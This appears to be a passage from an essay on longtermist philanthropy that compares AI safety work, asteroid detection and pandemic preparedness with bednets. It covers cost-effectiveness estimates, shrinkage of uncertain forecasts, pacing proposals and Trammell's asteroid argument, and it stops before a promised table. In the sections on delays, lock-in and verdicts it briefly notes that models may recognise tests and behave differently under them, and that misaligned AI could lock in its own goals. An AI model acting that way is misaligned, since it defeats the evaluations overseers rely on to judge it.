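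### The backfire argument

Thorstad argues that attempts to reduce AI risk can make it worse. His main example is OpenAI, in which effective altruists invested at least $30 million and many hours of work, hoping to steer the industry towards safety. Longtermists increasingly feel that the company has not been a strong advocate for safety, and the longtermists on its board lost their seats after a dispute in late 2023. The investment may have helped build a company that will develop dangerous systems, and the dispute may have reduced longtermists' influence in the technology industry.

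In his second example, which concerns regulation, longtermists lobbied for the United States to restrict exports of computing chips to China. This may have worsened relations between the two countries most able to start an AI race or a war. In both cases, a well-meant project could plausibly have caused harm, which may partly cancel its expected benefits.

Thorstad also doubts that philanthropists can have a large effect on the AI industry in either direction. The industry is so large and well funded that even wealthy donors may find it hard to change its course or delay it significantly. He takes this as a reason to expect rapid diminution, since a donor's chance of having a very large effect is small.

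The two arguments partly conflict. If $30 million was too little to make the AI industry safer, it was probably too little to make it much more dangerous. Thorstad could reply that it is easier to help start a company than to steer it later, so early funding can create a risk that later funding can't remove. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to fund AI developers, but a much weaker reason not to fund tests of their models or research that any company can use.

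Donors may not have to outspend the industry either. If an outside researcher finds a training method that makes models more reliable, developers can adopt it for almost nothing, and they have commercial reasons to do so. But those reasons might well have led developers to find the method themselves a few months later, in which case the donation only sped up its discovery by those few months. Outside funding should matter most where safety and profit conflict, but companies are also least likely to adopt the results in those cases.

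Thorstad also poses a dilemma. If existential risk is high, background risk limits what preventing one catastrophe can achieve, though this matters less for work on AI if AI is the main danger. If existential risk is low, as the superforecasters estimate, catastrophes worth preventing will be hard to find.

Thorstad notes that critics dispute both longtermists' accounts of the risks and their proposed remedies. Someone who accepts neither will think that longtermists have not yet found a swamping option in this field. The results on biased reasoning make it harder to say that there are no remedies, but they do not show that any remedy is worth more than bednets.

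### How much time a delay would buy

Slowing development is meant to give safety research time to catch up. Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Other research at the company continues during the delay, so each day without training postpones them by only an hour or two.

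A shorter delay can have a larger effect if it applies to every model. Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to help build the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. The next table gives the estimated effects.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Milestone | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay, once | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
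| 14-day wait for each model | 4 weeks | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each model | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for each model | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for each model | 3.5–5 months | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |

The estimates for superintelligence come from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They agree fairly well with Lifland's, but this is weak confirmation because both sets of estimates use the same organisation's model. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

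Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the total delay grew in proportion to the waiting period, delaying by a year would require a wait of about 174 days for every model. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14-day version almost absurd. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing is to stop the car. He supposes that the decisive period might last six more model generations, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

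Lifland would also prefer a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the United States' lead over China. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian countries might build advanced AI first.

A few people think a pause in AI development could itself be the disaster. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause might mean that humanity never builds superintelligence and loses most of its possible future. Few longtermists would accept this, since investors have returned to AI after earlier slumps and a delay of some decades would take up only a tiny part of a future lasting millions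 of years. Still, well-informed people disagree about whether a long pause would do good or harm, a doubt that did not arise about telescopes for detecting asteroids.

Regulation has a wider range of tools. Lifland supports Amodei's proposals for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, and thinks governments should be able to block dangerous models. These are known measures that governments could introduce, but their effect on the risk is unknown. Lifland accepts that, given the state of the science, decisions to block a model will involve contested judgements. Regulators would also depend on tests that the models may recognise as tests.

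### Locking in values or rulers

Technical progress may not last, because developers replace their models every few months and must align each new one. Mythos 5 shows that a later model can be worse than earlier ones. Making one generation of models safe has a lasting effect only if it helps humanity reach the much safer condition that longtermists who believe in a time of perils expect.

AI might also create persistent states of its own. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI could allow a government or a set of values to last for millions of years or more. Human institutions change because leaders die, successors disagree, officials rebel and later generations reinterpret the rules. AI could remove each of these causes. A regime could store its values as digital data and check every copy against the others. It could use AI systems to interpret those values and restart any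 system that drifted from them. It could also replace the officials and soldiers who might otherwise rebel with AI systems. If the regime also controlled the whole world, no rival could overthrow it.

Copying protects very well against random errors. Suppose a regime keeps ten copies of its founding instructions, each with a 1% chance of being lost in any year, and replaces lost copies annually. The chance of losing all ten in the same year is one in 10²⁰, and even over a million years it is only one in 10¹⁴.

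The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that the copies fail independently. If they all share a flaw that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing down the regime each year, the regime will last 10,000 years on average, no matter how many copies it keeps. Its chance of lasting a million years is about 1 in 10⁴³. A 10,000-year dictatorship would be terrible, but its effects would be far smaller than the argument from lock-in usually assumes.

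There are other reasons for doubt. The regime would need AI systems that follow their instructions faithfully for an extremely long time, and developers can't yet guarantee this for a single task. Someone would have to gain control of the world, or several powers would have to agree on what to preserve. No institution has lasted close to a million years, although none has had such tools. Persistence studies, on which Thorstad relies, provide little evidence about a technology that would remove the usual causes of change.

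Even if lock-in is possible, a donor needs to know which projects make a good outcome more likely. Preventing a permanent dictatorship seems clearly good, but promoting one set of values over another is much more controversial, and rival groups may cancel out each other's efforts. If misaligned AI systems locked in their own goals, the size of the loss would depend partly on whether their lives had value. In Tarsney's terms, the replacement of humanity by a valuable AI civilisation would be a positive nullifying event.

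The lock-in argument suggests a way that AI work could have very long-lasting effects. Asteroid detection lacks this way of affecting the future, because surviving an impact doesn't determine who will govern the survivors. But the argument for AI work depends on several uncertain steps, and the effect of a particular grant on any of them is even more uncertain.

### Verdicts

The verdicts below apply the three criteria to each approach, with lasting effects as a fourth test.

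| | Technical research | Regulation | Slowing development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exogenous risk | No: models may behave differently in tests | No: companies and rival countries adapt to rules | No: competitors can take the lead |
| Regular occurrence | No: researchers can count and reproduce lesser failures, but not catastrophes | No: there is no record of what rules do to the risk | No: estimates of the delay come from models of AI progress |
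| Tractable solution | Partly: some methods reduce misbehaviour in tests | Partly: governments know how to require tests and block models, but not how much this helps | Not yet: one company's delay buys little, and an international slowdown needs an agreement that doesn't exist |
| Lasting effect | Possibly: if it helps people through a dangerous transition | Possibly: if the rules survive or prevent a bad lock-in | Only indirectly: if people use the time well |

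AI fails the exogenous risk criterion more clearly than any other major cause, because both the people who create the hazard and the systems themselves may respond to efforts to control it. Competition between companies hinders regulation and slower development most and technical research least, since companies can all use the same technical methods. Models that recognise tests are the biggest problem for technical research, but affect regulation and slower development least.

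AI risk also fails the regular occurrence criterion, and more records of the present kind would not change that. A thousand well-documented break-ins would give a good estimate of how often they happen, but would help to estimate the chance of catastrophe only if researchers also had a tested theory of how small failures become large ones.

Technical research comes closest to meeting the tractable solutions criterion, because it has methods whose effects people have measured. Regulation may be more powerful, since it can bind every company in a country at once, but a bad rule can do harm on the same scale. Slowing development could matter most if the leading countries agreed to do it together, but as a project for one company or donor, it currently has the weakest case of the three.

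## Whether weak evidence should exclude a cause or only lower its estimate

Work on AI risk fails two of the three criteria and at best partly meets the third. A donor could treat the criteria as requirements and exclude any cause that fails one, however large its estimated benefits. Alternatively, the donor could lower the estimate for a poorly understood cause and then compare the lower figure with the estimates for other causes. The choice matters most for AI, which has some of the weakest evidence and some of the highest estimates of any longtermist cause.

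### Three causes on the same scale

Greaves and MacAskill estimate the value of work on asteroids, pandemics and AI in the same units, so one can compare all three with bednets, which save 0.025 lives per $100.

| | Further asteroid detection | Pandemic preparedness | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1.2 billion | $250 billion | $1 billion |
| Cut in the risk of extinction, or of something as bad | 1 in 300 billion | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 100,000 |
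| Lives saved per $100, main estimate | 300,000 | 200 million | 1 trillion |
| Lives saved per $100, low estimate | 0.3 | 200 | 1 million |
| Lives saved per $100, restricted estimate | 0.00003 | 0.02 | 100 |
| Future lives needed to match bednets | 9 × 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ |

On the main and low estimates, all three causes do more good than bednets. On the restricted estimate, further asteroid detection, which has the best evidence, does about 1/900 as much good as bednets, while AI safety, which has the worst evidence, does 4,000 times as much good as bednets. A donor who accepted the restricted estimate but excluded every cause that failed the criteria would reject AI safety and keep asteroid detection.

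This is partly because astronomers know enough to show that the remaining risk from asteroids is tiny, and nobody can show the same for AI. Good evidence often shows that a cause is poor value, so a donor who excludes causes with weak evidence still needs to estimate the value of the rest.

The pandemic figure is based on work by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who used three methods to estimate the chance that a pandemic causes extinction within a century. Their estimates ranged from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. Greaves and MacAskill dropped the method with the highest estimate, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie themselves consider flawed. They took the geometric mean of the other two, about 1 in 22,000, and assumed that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut this risk by 1%. This gives 0.018 lives per $100 before rounding, just short of the benchmark. Pandemic preparedness would match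 bednets if the same work cost about $180 billion, and Greaves and MacAskill put $250 billion at the extreme upper end of expected costs.

The AI figure has only two inputs. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe over the next century, and they estimate that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of that risk. Multiplying the two cuts the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. If the future holds 10¹⁴ lives, that saves a billion lives for a billion dollars, or 100 lives per $100.

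The first assumption, about a quarter of the superforecasters' 0.38%, looks even more cautious now than it did in 2021. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of extinction from AI within three decades at 10–20%.

The second assumption is harder to defend because Greaves and MacAskill cite no evidence for it, though they did stress how neglected the field was. In 2021 the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving was the only major foundation that focused on AI risk. It spent less than $30 million a year on the field, so $1 billion would have paid for more than 30 years of those grants. An extra billion may achieve less now that governments test models and companies sometimes delay them for safety reasons, but researchers also have better methods to spend it on.

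Greaves and MacAskill describe what someone would have to believe to reject their conclusion: a future of only 10¹⁴ lives, a 0.001% risk from AI, and a billion dollars that removes only 0.001% of that risk. AI safety would then save 0.001 lives per $100. They call this combination unreasonable but admit this is contentious. A sceptic doesn't need to go that far, since raising both percentages to 0.005% would still make AI safety no more cost-effective than bednets. The same is true if a sceptic accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% risk but thinks $1 billion would reduce it by only one part in 1.5 million, so the dispute is mostly about what the money would achieve.

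### How far doubt lowers the AI estimate

The shrinkage formula in Thorstad's note multiplies a forecast by D, which falls as the forecast's error grows relative to the spread of the prior. To bring the AI figure down from 100 lives to 0.025, D has to be 0.00025:

1/(1 + σ_ε²/σ_U²) = 0.00025, so σ_ε/σ_U = √3,999 ≈ 63

The error must be about 63 times the prior's spread on the restricted estimate, 6,300 times on the low estimate and 6.3 million times on the main one.

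A ratio of 63 may not be extreme for someone who doubts that any project does very much good. Suppose the error in the AI forecast has a standard deviation of 100 lives per $100, as large as the forecast itself. The table shows how the result depends on the prior.

| Standard deviation of the prior, in lives per $100 | Weight on the forecast (D) | Estimate after shrinkage, in lives per $100 | Compared with bednets |
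|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 1 in 16 million | 0.000006 | 1/4,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 2/5 |
| 1.6 | 1 in 3,900 | 0.026 | About equal |
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 40 times |
| 100 | 1 in 2 | 50 | 2,000 times |

AI safety comes out ahead only if one thought, before seeing the forecast, that it was fairly normal for a project to do over 60 times as much good or harm as bednets. The other longtermist causes don't support such a wide prior. On the restricted estimate, even the original asteroid survey saved only 0.05 lives per $100. A longtermist can reply that asteroids are a poor guide, because AI risk may be thousands of times larger.

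A normal prior is also doubtful. With a standard deviation of 0.05, it puts an effect of one life per $100 at 20 standard deviations from the centre, which makes such an effect practically impossible. If someone is instead 99% sure of this narrow prior but gives a 1% chance to a wide one with a standard deviation of 100, the same forecast, with the same error, gives an estimate of about 0.45 lives per $100, or 18 times as much as bednets. AI safety beats bednets as long as the wide prior has more than about a 1 in 1,800 chance of being right. A donor cannot determine from any data whether that chance should be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, so the formula mostly moves the disagreement to the choice of prior.

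The formula could also count the same doubt twice. Greaves and MacAskill present both inputs as cautious lower limits and say their numbers are reasonable even after allowing for considerations nobody has thought of. If they have already lowered the estimate for poor evidence, the formula shouldn't do it again. But they don't show how much they lowered it, so a reader can't tell how much shrinkage is still needed.

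### If no single number is justified

People who think that any precise probability for AI risk is arbitrary can use imprecise probabilities, which replace a single estimate with the set of estimates that the evidence allows. One option is then better than another only if it does better under every estimate in the set.

Suppose a donor's estimates for AI safety run from −1 to 100 lives saved per $100. The estimate would be −1 if $1 billion prevented 1% of AI catastrophes but caused new ones amounting to 1.01%. The donor can't rank AI safety above bednets, because it might do harm, or below them, because it might do 4,000 times as much good. Estimates this imprecise therefore permit the donor to fund AI safety but don't require it.

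Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable set of estimates includes one as low as 0.001 lives per $100, though they are less sure of this than of their claim about single estimates. The possibility of net harm is a more serious problem. They think it "overly pessimistic" to insist that AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed, but a donor with imprecise probabilities needs only one acceptable estimate on which the work does net harm to exclude it.

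Bednets also have long-run effects, which the benchmark leaves out, so cluelessness applies to them too. A donor too unsure to say whether AI safety work helps the far future is probably too unsure to say whether bednets do. Cluelessness is therefore only a weak reason to prefer bednets, though it is a good reason to doubt the ranking.

Ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones, gives a more direct reason to prefer well-understood causes. In an example from Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they are given. Donors may prefer bednets to AI safety for the same reason, since the odds that bednets will help are better known.

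Greaves and MacAskill consider this preference irrational. They add that an altruist who has it should worry about uncertainty in how the world goes, not in their own contribution. Suppose you will already win $100 if a ball drawn from the unknown urn is red. A free bet that pays $100 if the same ball is black would then guarantee you $100. A bet on the known urn seems less uncertain by itself, but it would leave you unsure of your total winnings. Similarly, humanity's survival is already very uncertain, and paying for safety work need not make it more so.

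### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another way to exclude speculative causes is to ignore very small probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. They imagine choosing between saving 1,000 lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has 1,000 times the expected value, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the 1,000 will die. Many people think it is at least permissible to save the 1,000.

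However, a rule against such gambles would exclude the asteroid and pandemic programmes before AI safety. If a donor ignores any chance below one in a million of making the difference, that excludes further asteroid detection, because the entire $1.2 billion programme cuts the risk by only about 3 in a trillion. The original asteroid survey, at 1 in 3 billion, and the $250 billion pandemic programme also fall below the threshold, while AI safety, at 1 in 100,000, is above it.

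Greaves and MacAskill point out that ordinary people take much smaller risks seriously. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one-in-a-million chance of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. The comparison is less helpful for individual donors, because someone who gives $10,000 to AI safety has only about a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe, if the effect is proportional to the money. But 100,000 such donors together give $1 billion and have a 1 in 100,000 chance. If a rule excluded the cause for each donor because the individual chance is so small, it would prevent a project that a government could fund under the same rule.

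The donor could instead ignore tiny chances of an enormous future, such as a galaxy full of people. The main estimate relies on these chances, which Tarsney calls "Pascalian" probabilities. Dropping them leaves something like the restricted estimate, on which asteroid detection fails and AI safety still passes. This doesn't make the AI figure more trustworthy, since both of its inputs are guesses. A rule that ignores small probabilities can even favour overconfident people, because they give larger ones.

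Such a rule also has theoretical problems. Beckstead and Thomas describe a long series of gambles that starts with a guaranteed benefit. In each new gamble, the chance of winning is slightly lower but the prize is much larger. If each chance is 1% smaller than the last, the chance falls to one in a trillion after about 2,750 steps. Someone who prefers the first gamble to the last must refuse at least one step, however large the increase in the prize, or accept that each gamble can be better than the one before it while the first is still better than the last.

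Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, extends this argument to longtermism. Critics often reject longtermism on moral grounds alone, so they would reject it even if people had excellent ways to help the far future. Wilkinson considers a choice between certainly improving every present life and having at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of improving the lives of vast numbers of future people. Anyone who says the first option is always at least as good must give up some very plausible principle. For example, they may have to let the ranking of two options depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, even though neither option affects those people.

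Wilkinson concludes that appealing to facts about the world is a more promising way to deny longtermism. That favours lowering a cause's estimate over excluding the cause, because an estimate changes with such facts. But Wilkinson's result doesn't show that AI safety is worth funding, because the benefits in the examples can be as large as the argument requires.

### Counting only people alive today

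Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people now alive is 0.1%, and $1 billion cuts it by 1 in 100,000. That saves an expected 80,000 lives, or 0.008 per $100, about a third as many as bednets save, without counting any future generations. If the risk is 1% and the money cuts it by the same proportion, the figure is 0.08, more than three times as many as bednets. The break-even risk is about 0.3%. The argument is strongest if the danger is near, because most of today's adults will die of other causes before the end of the century.

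In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply standard cost-benefit analysis to a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume the package would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

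Shulman and Thornley accept that there are no long-run frequencies for such catastrophes. They rely on near misses, statistical models and technological trends, and argue that the risk often only needs to exceed some low value. To support the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk, they ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit our evidence, and judge that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. The package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, so the assumption doesn't have to be exact, but it is still a judgement.

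In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a 0.3% mortality risk. His baseline is a 1% risk of extinction from AI within ten years. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. With no value placed on future generations, the best amount to spend in his model is 15.8% of GDP every year. Across ten million simulations with other assumptions, the average is 8.1%, though the best amount is zero in a third of them. It is also zero if the baseline risk is only 0.1%, the figure that Greaves and MacAskill use.

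The baseline result seems to depend on mistakenly counting the effects of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Jones says Americans should be willing to pay about $100,000 each to avoid a 1% risk of death. The recommended spending cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person. But that spending is 15.8% of an average income of $85,000, which is about $13,400 a year, or $134,000 over ten years.

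The three sources also differ greatly in their assumptions about what spending can achieve. The table compares these assumptions, using a US population of 330 million and, for Jones, the effect of the first dollars spent.

| Source | Cut in risk from $1 billion | Lives of people alive today saved per $100 | Cost per American life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill, with a 0.1% risk | 1 in 100,000 | 0.008 | $300,000 |
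| Greaves and MacAskill, with a 1% risk | 1 in 10,000 | 0.08 | $30,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley | 1 in 400,000 | 0.001 | $2.2 million |
| Jones, with a 1% risk | 1 in 8 million | 0.0001 | $25 million |

For the same level of risk, Greaves and MacAskill assume that money is about 800 times as effective as Jones does. A US government that values a life at $10 million should spend more if it accepts their assumptions or Shulman and Thornley's, but not if it accepts Jones's baseline. A donor who could buy bednets should choose AI safety for the sake of present people only in the second row. Someone who accepts Jones's view of effectiveness but also counts 10¹⁴ future lives would estimate 0.12 lives saved per $100 even at a 0.1% risk, nearly five times the figure for bednets. So the far future still matters for donors, even if governments can often ignore it.

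Other economists have argued for large budgets. In January 2026, Stanford GSB reported Jones's view that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that even an unlikely catastrophe justifies heavy spending on safety. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that much of this work assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without analyzing its incentives to harm or help them.

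Some decisions about AI don't depend much on the level of risk. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that divides its computing power between customers, research on new capabilities and safety research. Gan compares taking computing power for extra safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. In the baseline, taking it from customers causes a smaller loss if they will get more than 63.5% of the computing power once development is complete. This threshold is the same whether the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% or 75%. The figures describe an assumed scenario, so they can't show that safety research works, but they show that people who disagree about the size of a risk can sometimes agree on how to reduce it.

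### Arguments for a gate

Lowering a cause's estimate for weak evidence may be too easy to offset. If a donor divides the estimated value of AI safety by 1,000 because the evidence is poor, a supporter can more than reverse the reduction by assuming a future population a million times larger.

The shrinkage formula offers a partial defence, because larger forecasts should usually have larger errors. Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of one life per $100 and every forecast has an error as large as itself. A forecast of one life per $100 then shrinks to 0.5, a forecast of 100 to 0.01, and a forecast of a million to one millionth. Beyond a certain point, a larger forecast should therefore lower the donor's estimate.

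This defence works only if the prior is about lives saved. If the donor's prior is instead about how much $1 billion can reduce the risk, a larger future multiplies the prior and the forecast equally, so D stays the same. Moving from the restricted to the main estimate makes AI safety ten billion times as valuable, and a fixed weight does not offset that increase.

Sceptics would do better to question the size of the future directly. If extinction risk stays at 20% per century, as in Thorstad's model, the future holds about 5 × 10¹⁰ expected lives. The AI figure then falls to 0.05 lives per $100, only twice as good as bednets, before adjusting for weak evidence.

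Excluding causes with weak evidence might also protect donors from choosing whichever cause has the most exaggerated estimate. Suppose 1,000 projects are all exactly as good as bednets, but each estimate is typically too high or too low by a factor of ten. The best-looking project will probably seem more than 1,000 times as good as bednets. Donors can correct for this if they know the size of the errors, but otherwise they may reasonably prefer a simple rule for excluding causes.

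Requiring a track record and a proven remedy can exclude good causes as well as bad ones. Greaves and MacAskill discuss a would-be longtermist in the Middle Ages, who would probably not have thought of the benefits of science and might have tried to improve the future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by violence. The requirement might have prevented that mistake, but it would also have ruled out funding early scientific research, which had no record of transforming the world either. A strict requirement can also keep a cause excluded, because a cause that nobody funds may never get the research it needs to qualify.

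Thorstad's burden of proof is the closest thing in the literature to a rule that excludes causes with weak evidence, but he doesn't use it to rule out whole causes. In his talk, he says that a philanthropist open to any cause "could do far worse than funding a longtermist cause".

A narrower requirement is easier to defend. Donors could require good reason to believe that a project does more good than harm, and then account for other weaknesses in the evidence by giving its estimate less weight. Research that makes today's AI models more reliable might pass this test, while an investment in a new AI developer might not. The test is useful because shrinkage never turns a positive forecast negative, so a donor who relies on shrinkage alone could still fund a harmful project that they wrongly expect to do good.

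## Whether excluding causes narrows longtermism

A donor who applies the strictest requirement would give up on AI safety, nuclear war and everything else that doesn't resemble asteroid detection. Philip Trammell argued in Mathers's 2025 Forum thread that such exclusions don't imply that longtermism covers much less than its supporters claim, because a single good enough option can make longtermism true of a decision, however many other options fail.

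### Trammell's argument

Trammell thinks that Greaves and MacAskill refuted *The scope of longtermism* before Thorstad wrote it. His argument uses two organisations that Greaves and MacAskill describe as needing much more money for work on asteroids, the Planetary Society and the B612 Foundation. It has three premises:

1. Nothing a donor can fund does more good in the short term than the best charity recommended by GiveWell, for which bednets can stand in.
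2. The same money given to asteroid monitoring does more than twice as much good in the long term as bednets do in the short term.
3. The donor is free to give to asteroid monitoring.

So the donor's best option, whatever it is, does more good in the long term than in the short term. A donor with $1 million could save 250 lives through bednets or, on Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate of the future's size, about 2,800 through further asteroid detection. The best option must therefore do at least as much good as saving 2,800 lives. At most 250 of those lives can come from short-term benefits, because no option does more short-term good than bednets, so the other 2,550 or so must come from long-term benefits.

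More generally, let B be the short-term good that bednets do, and suppose asteroid monitoring does k times as much good in the long term. Then the long-term good of the best option is at least

kB − B = (k − 1)B

which is more than B whenever k is more than 2. The proof assumes that an option's total value is its short-term value plus its long-term value, and that asteroid monitoring does no net harm in the short term.

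This does not imply that the donor should fund asteroid monitoring. If AI safety does more good than asteroid monitoring, it may be the best option, and most of its benefits must lie in the far future. The donor can ignore AI safety if it is worthless or harmful. Trammell points out that the best option could be bednets if they did enough long-term good, for instance by saving the life of a future AI safety researcher.

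Thorstad's swamping longtermism requires slightly more, because the best option must also be near-best for the far future. In the talk, Thorstad derives this from what he calls a strong swamping option, one whose long-term benefit is, say, ten times any available short-term effect. If no option does net short-term harm, the best option can gain at most B in the short term by giving up long-term benefits. So when the largest long-term benefit available is at least 10B, the best option keeps at least 90% of it. On the low estimate, further asteroid detection does about 11 times as much good as bednets, so it just meets this standard too.

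### Whether asteroid monitoring is good enough

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Trammell suggests they could argue that other charities do far more good in the short term than GiveWell's favourites, that preventing extinction is bad, or that the asteroid organisations would steal the money. On the low estimate, a short-term project would have to be more than about five and a half times as good as bednets for the argument to fail. Some work on factory farming, which Greaves and MacAskill leave aside, might be that good.

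David T raised two more serious doubts. If AI will soon be able to destroy humanity or to deal with asteroids by itself, asteroid monitoring may matter for only about three decades. Greaves and MacAskill count a century of benefits, so this would cut monitoring's advantage over bednets from about 11 times to a little over three. Trammell's conclusion would still hold, but the proof would guarantee only that the best option has about 70% of the largest long-term benefit available.

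The other doubt is whether asteroid detection can use more money. Newberry thinks astronomers have already tracked every near-Earth asteroid over 1 km across, if the best models of the asteroid population are right. The remaining risk comes from the chance that the models are wrong, so new money would fund tests of the models and searches for anything the surveys missed. Coefficient Giving adds that substantially reducing the remaining risk would require a new telescope. A small gift to a charity can't buy a telescope, and its value may be far above or below the average for a $1.2 billion programme. David T thought that Thorstad may have chosen Congress's decision because starting the first large survey clearly made a difference, while an extra donation to a charity might not.

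Short-term benefits wouldn't make up for a weak long-term case. Coefficient Giving cites a 2010 US National Research Council estimate that the remaining risk from asteroids was equivalent to fewer than 100 deaths a year. Eliminating that risk for a century would save at most 10,000 lives, while spending $1.2 billion on bednets would save 300,000.

Even if asteroid detection has room for the next dollar, it can use only a limited amount of money. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and MacAskill imagine Shivani, who has $10,000 and will consider any project that would improve the world. About 120,000 gifts of that size would pay for the rest of the asteroid search. Trammell's argument can hold for each of those donors as they decide, but it fails for the next one, who needs another swamping option. Greaves and MacAskill would suggest funding research into new options or saving the money until one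 appears. Neither resembles asteroid detection, so a donor who insists on the three criteria would have to reject both.

Trammell accepted that David T's doubts were reasonable objections to the premise about asteroid monitoring, but he pointed out that neither appears in Thorstad's paper.

### What Thorstad concedes

Thorstad accepted Trammell's conclusion in the earlier draft. Thorstad called someone in Shivani's position a cause-neutral philanthropist, and said in the talk that "absolutely nothing I've said in this paper should touch the argument" for longtermism in such a case. Thorstad's objections in the draft were to longtermism in other decisions, especially choices between projects within one cause.

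In the talk, Thorstad gives the example of choosing between two deworming programmes. Deworming could affect the far future in countless ways. It might help a region that becomes a centre of innovation and speeds up space travel, or money spent on the wrong region might have the opposite effect. A donor can't easily show that good effects are likelier than bad ones. Washing out is therefore a much bigger problem for deworming than for asteroid detection, where nearly all of the long-term benefit comes through a single effect, a lower chance of extinction.

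Thorstad concedes less in the later text, because his favourable example is Congress's decision rather than a donor's choice today. He also shifts from discussing choices within a cause to discussing longtermist causes themselves, such as AI safety. He still allows that longtermism may be "true and important in some contemporary decision problems", but he doesn't say whether donating to asteroid monitoring today is one of them.

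Trammell's complaint is fair against this version. Thorstad's reasons for thinking that Congress avoided the three factors apply almost equally well now. The main change is in the cost-effectiveness of the search. To deny that today's donor has a swamping option, Thorstad would need an argument about cost-effectiveness that goes beyond the three factors.

Both could still be right about how far longtermism reaches. David T compared longtermism to "murderism". Most people can imagine a case in which murder would have the best consequences, such as killing Hitler as a baby, but that doesn't make murder a sensible priority in general. The comparison is a little unfair to Trammell, whose argument covers every donor with a free choice, not just one strange case. But most decisions are not about where to donate, and the argument doesn't apply to those.

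Greaves and Tarsney give the example of a transport minister planning a city's transport system. If the minister tried to give the money for it to AI safety research or asteroid monitoring, senior officials or the courts would stop it. Someone choosing between cereal and toast doesn't have the option of funding those causes either.

Longtermism may be true of a decision about which cause to support but false of all the smaller decisions that follow from it. The minister can't spend the transport budget on telescopes, but the legislature that set the budget could have funded them. Similarly, a donor who has decided to give only to deworming charities has a short list to choose from, but asteroid monitoring was an option when they chose deworming.

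### An asteroid argument for AI spending

One reader of the thread asked why longtermists don't give their money to asteroid monitoring if it is such a good option. Trammell answered that almost all of them think something else is better. Greaves and MacAskill used asteroids as a conservative example, because the benefit is small but fairly well measured.

Another commenter called this a motte and bailey: defending a modest claim when challenged while acting on a much bolder one. In the commenter's account, longtermists spend heavily on AI, critics object that AI lacks the features that make the asteroid case convincing, and longtermists reply by pointing to asteroids. Trammell replied that he was defending neither AI spending nor longtermism. He claimed only that Thorstad's paper fails to answer Greaves and MacAskill.

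For Trammell's purpose, the asteroid case is an existence proof, so one example is enough. Greaves and MacAskill likewise set out to show that "at least one option" has far-future benefits much greater than those of bednets. An example that does this can support longtermism without supporting any other longtermist project.

The critics are therefore right that the asteroid argument does not justify spending on AI. A donor who accepts Trammell's reasoning and gives to AI safety still needs evidence that AI safety does more good than asteroid monitoring. The charge is weaker against people who fund AI safety to protect people alive today. In the podcast episode *#18 David Thorstad*, Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that a newer wave of effective altruists argues that nobody has to be a longtermist to worry about AI.

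The asteroid example also supports longtermism on only some estimates of the future's size. The table shows how much good each cause does compared with bednets, using Greaves and MacAskill's figures.
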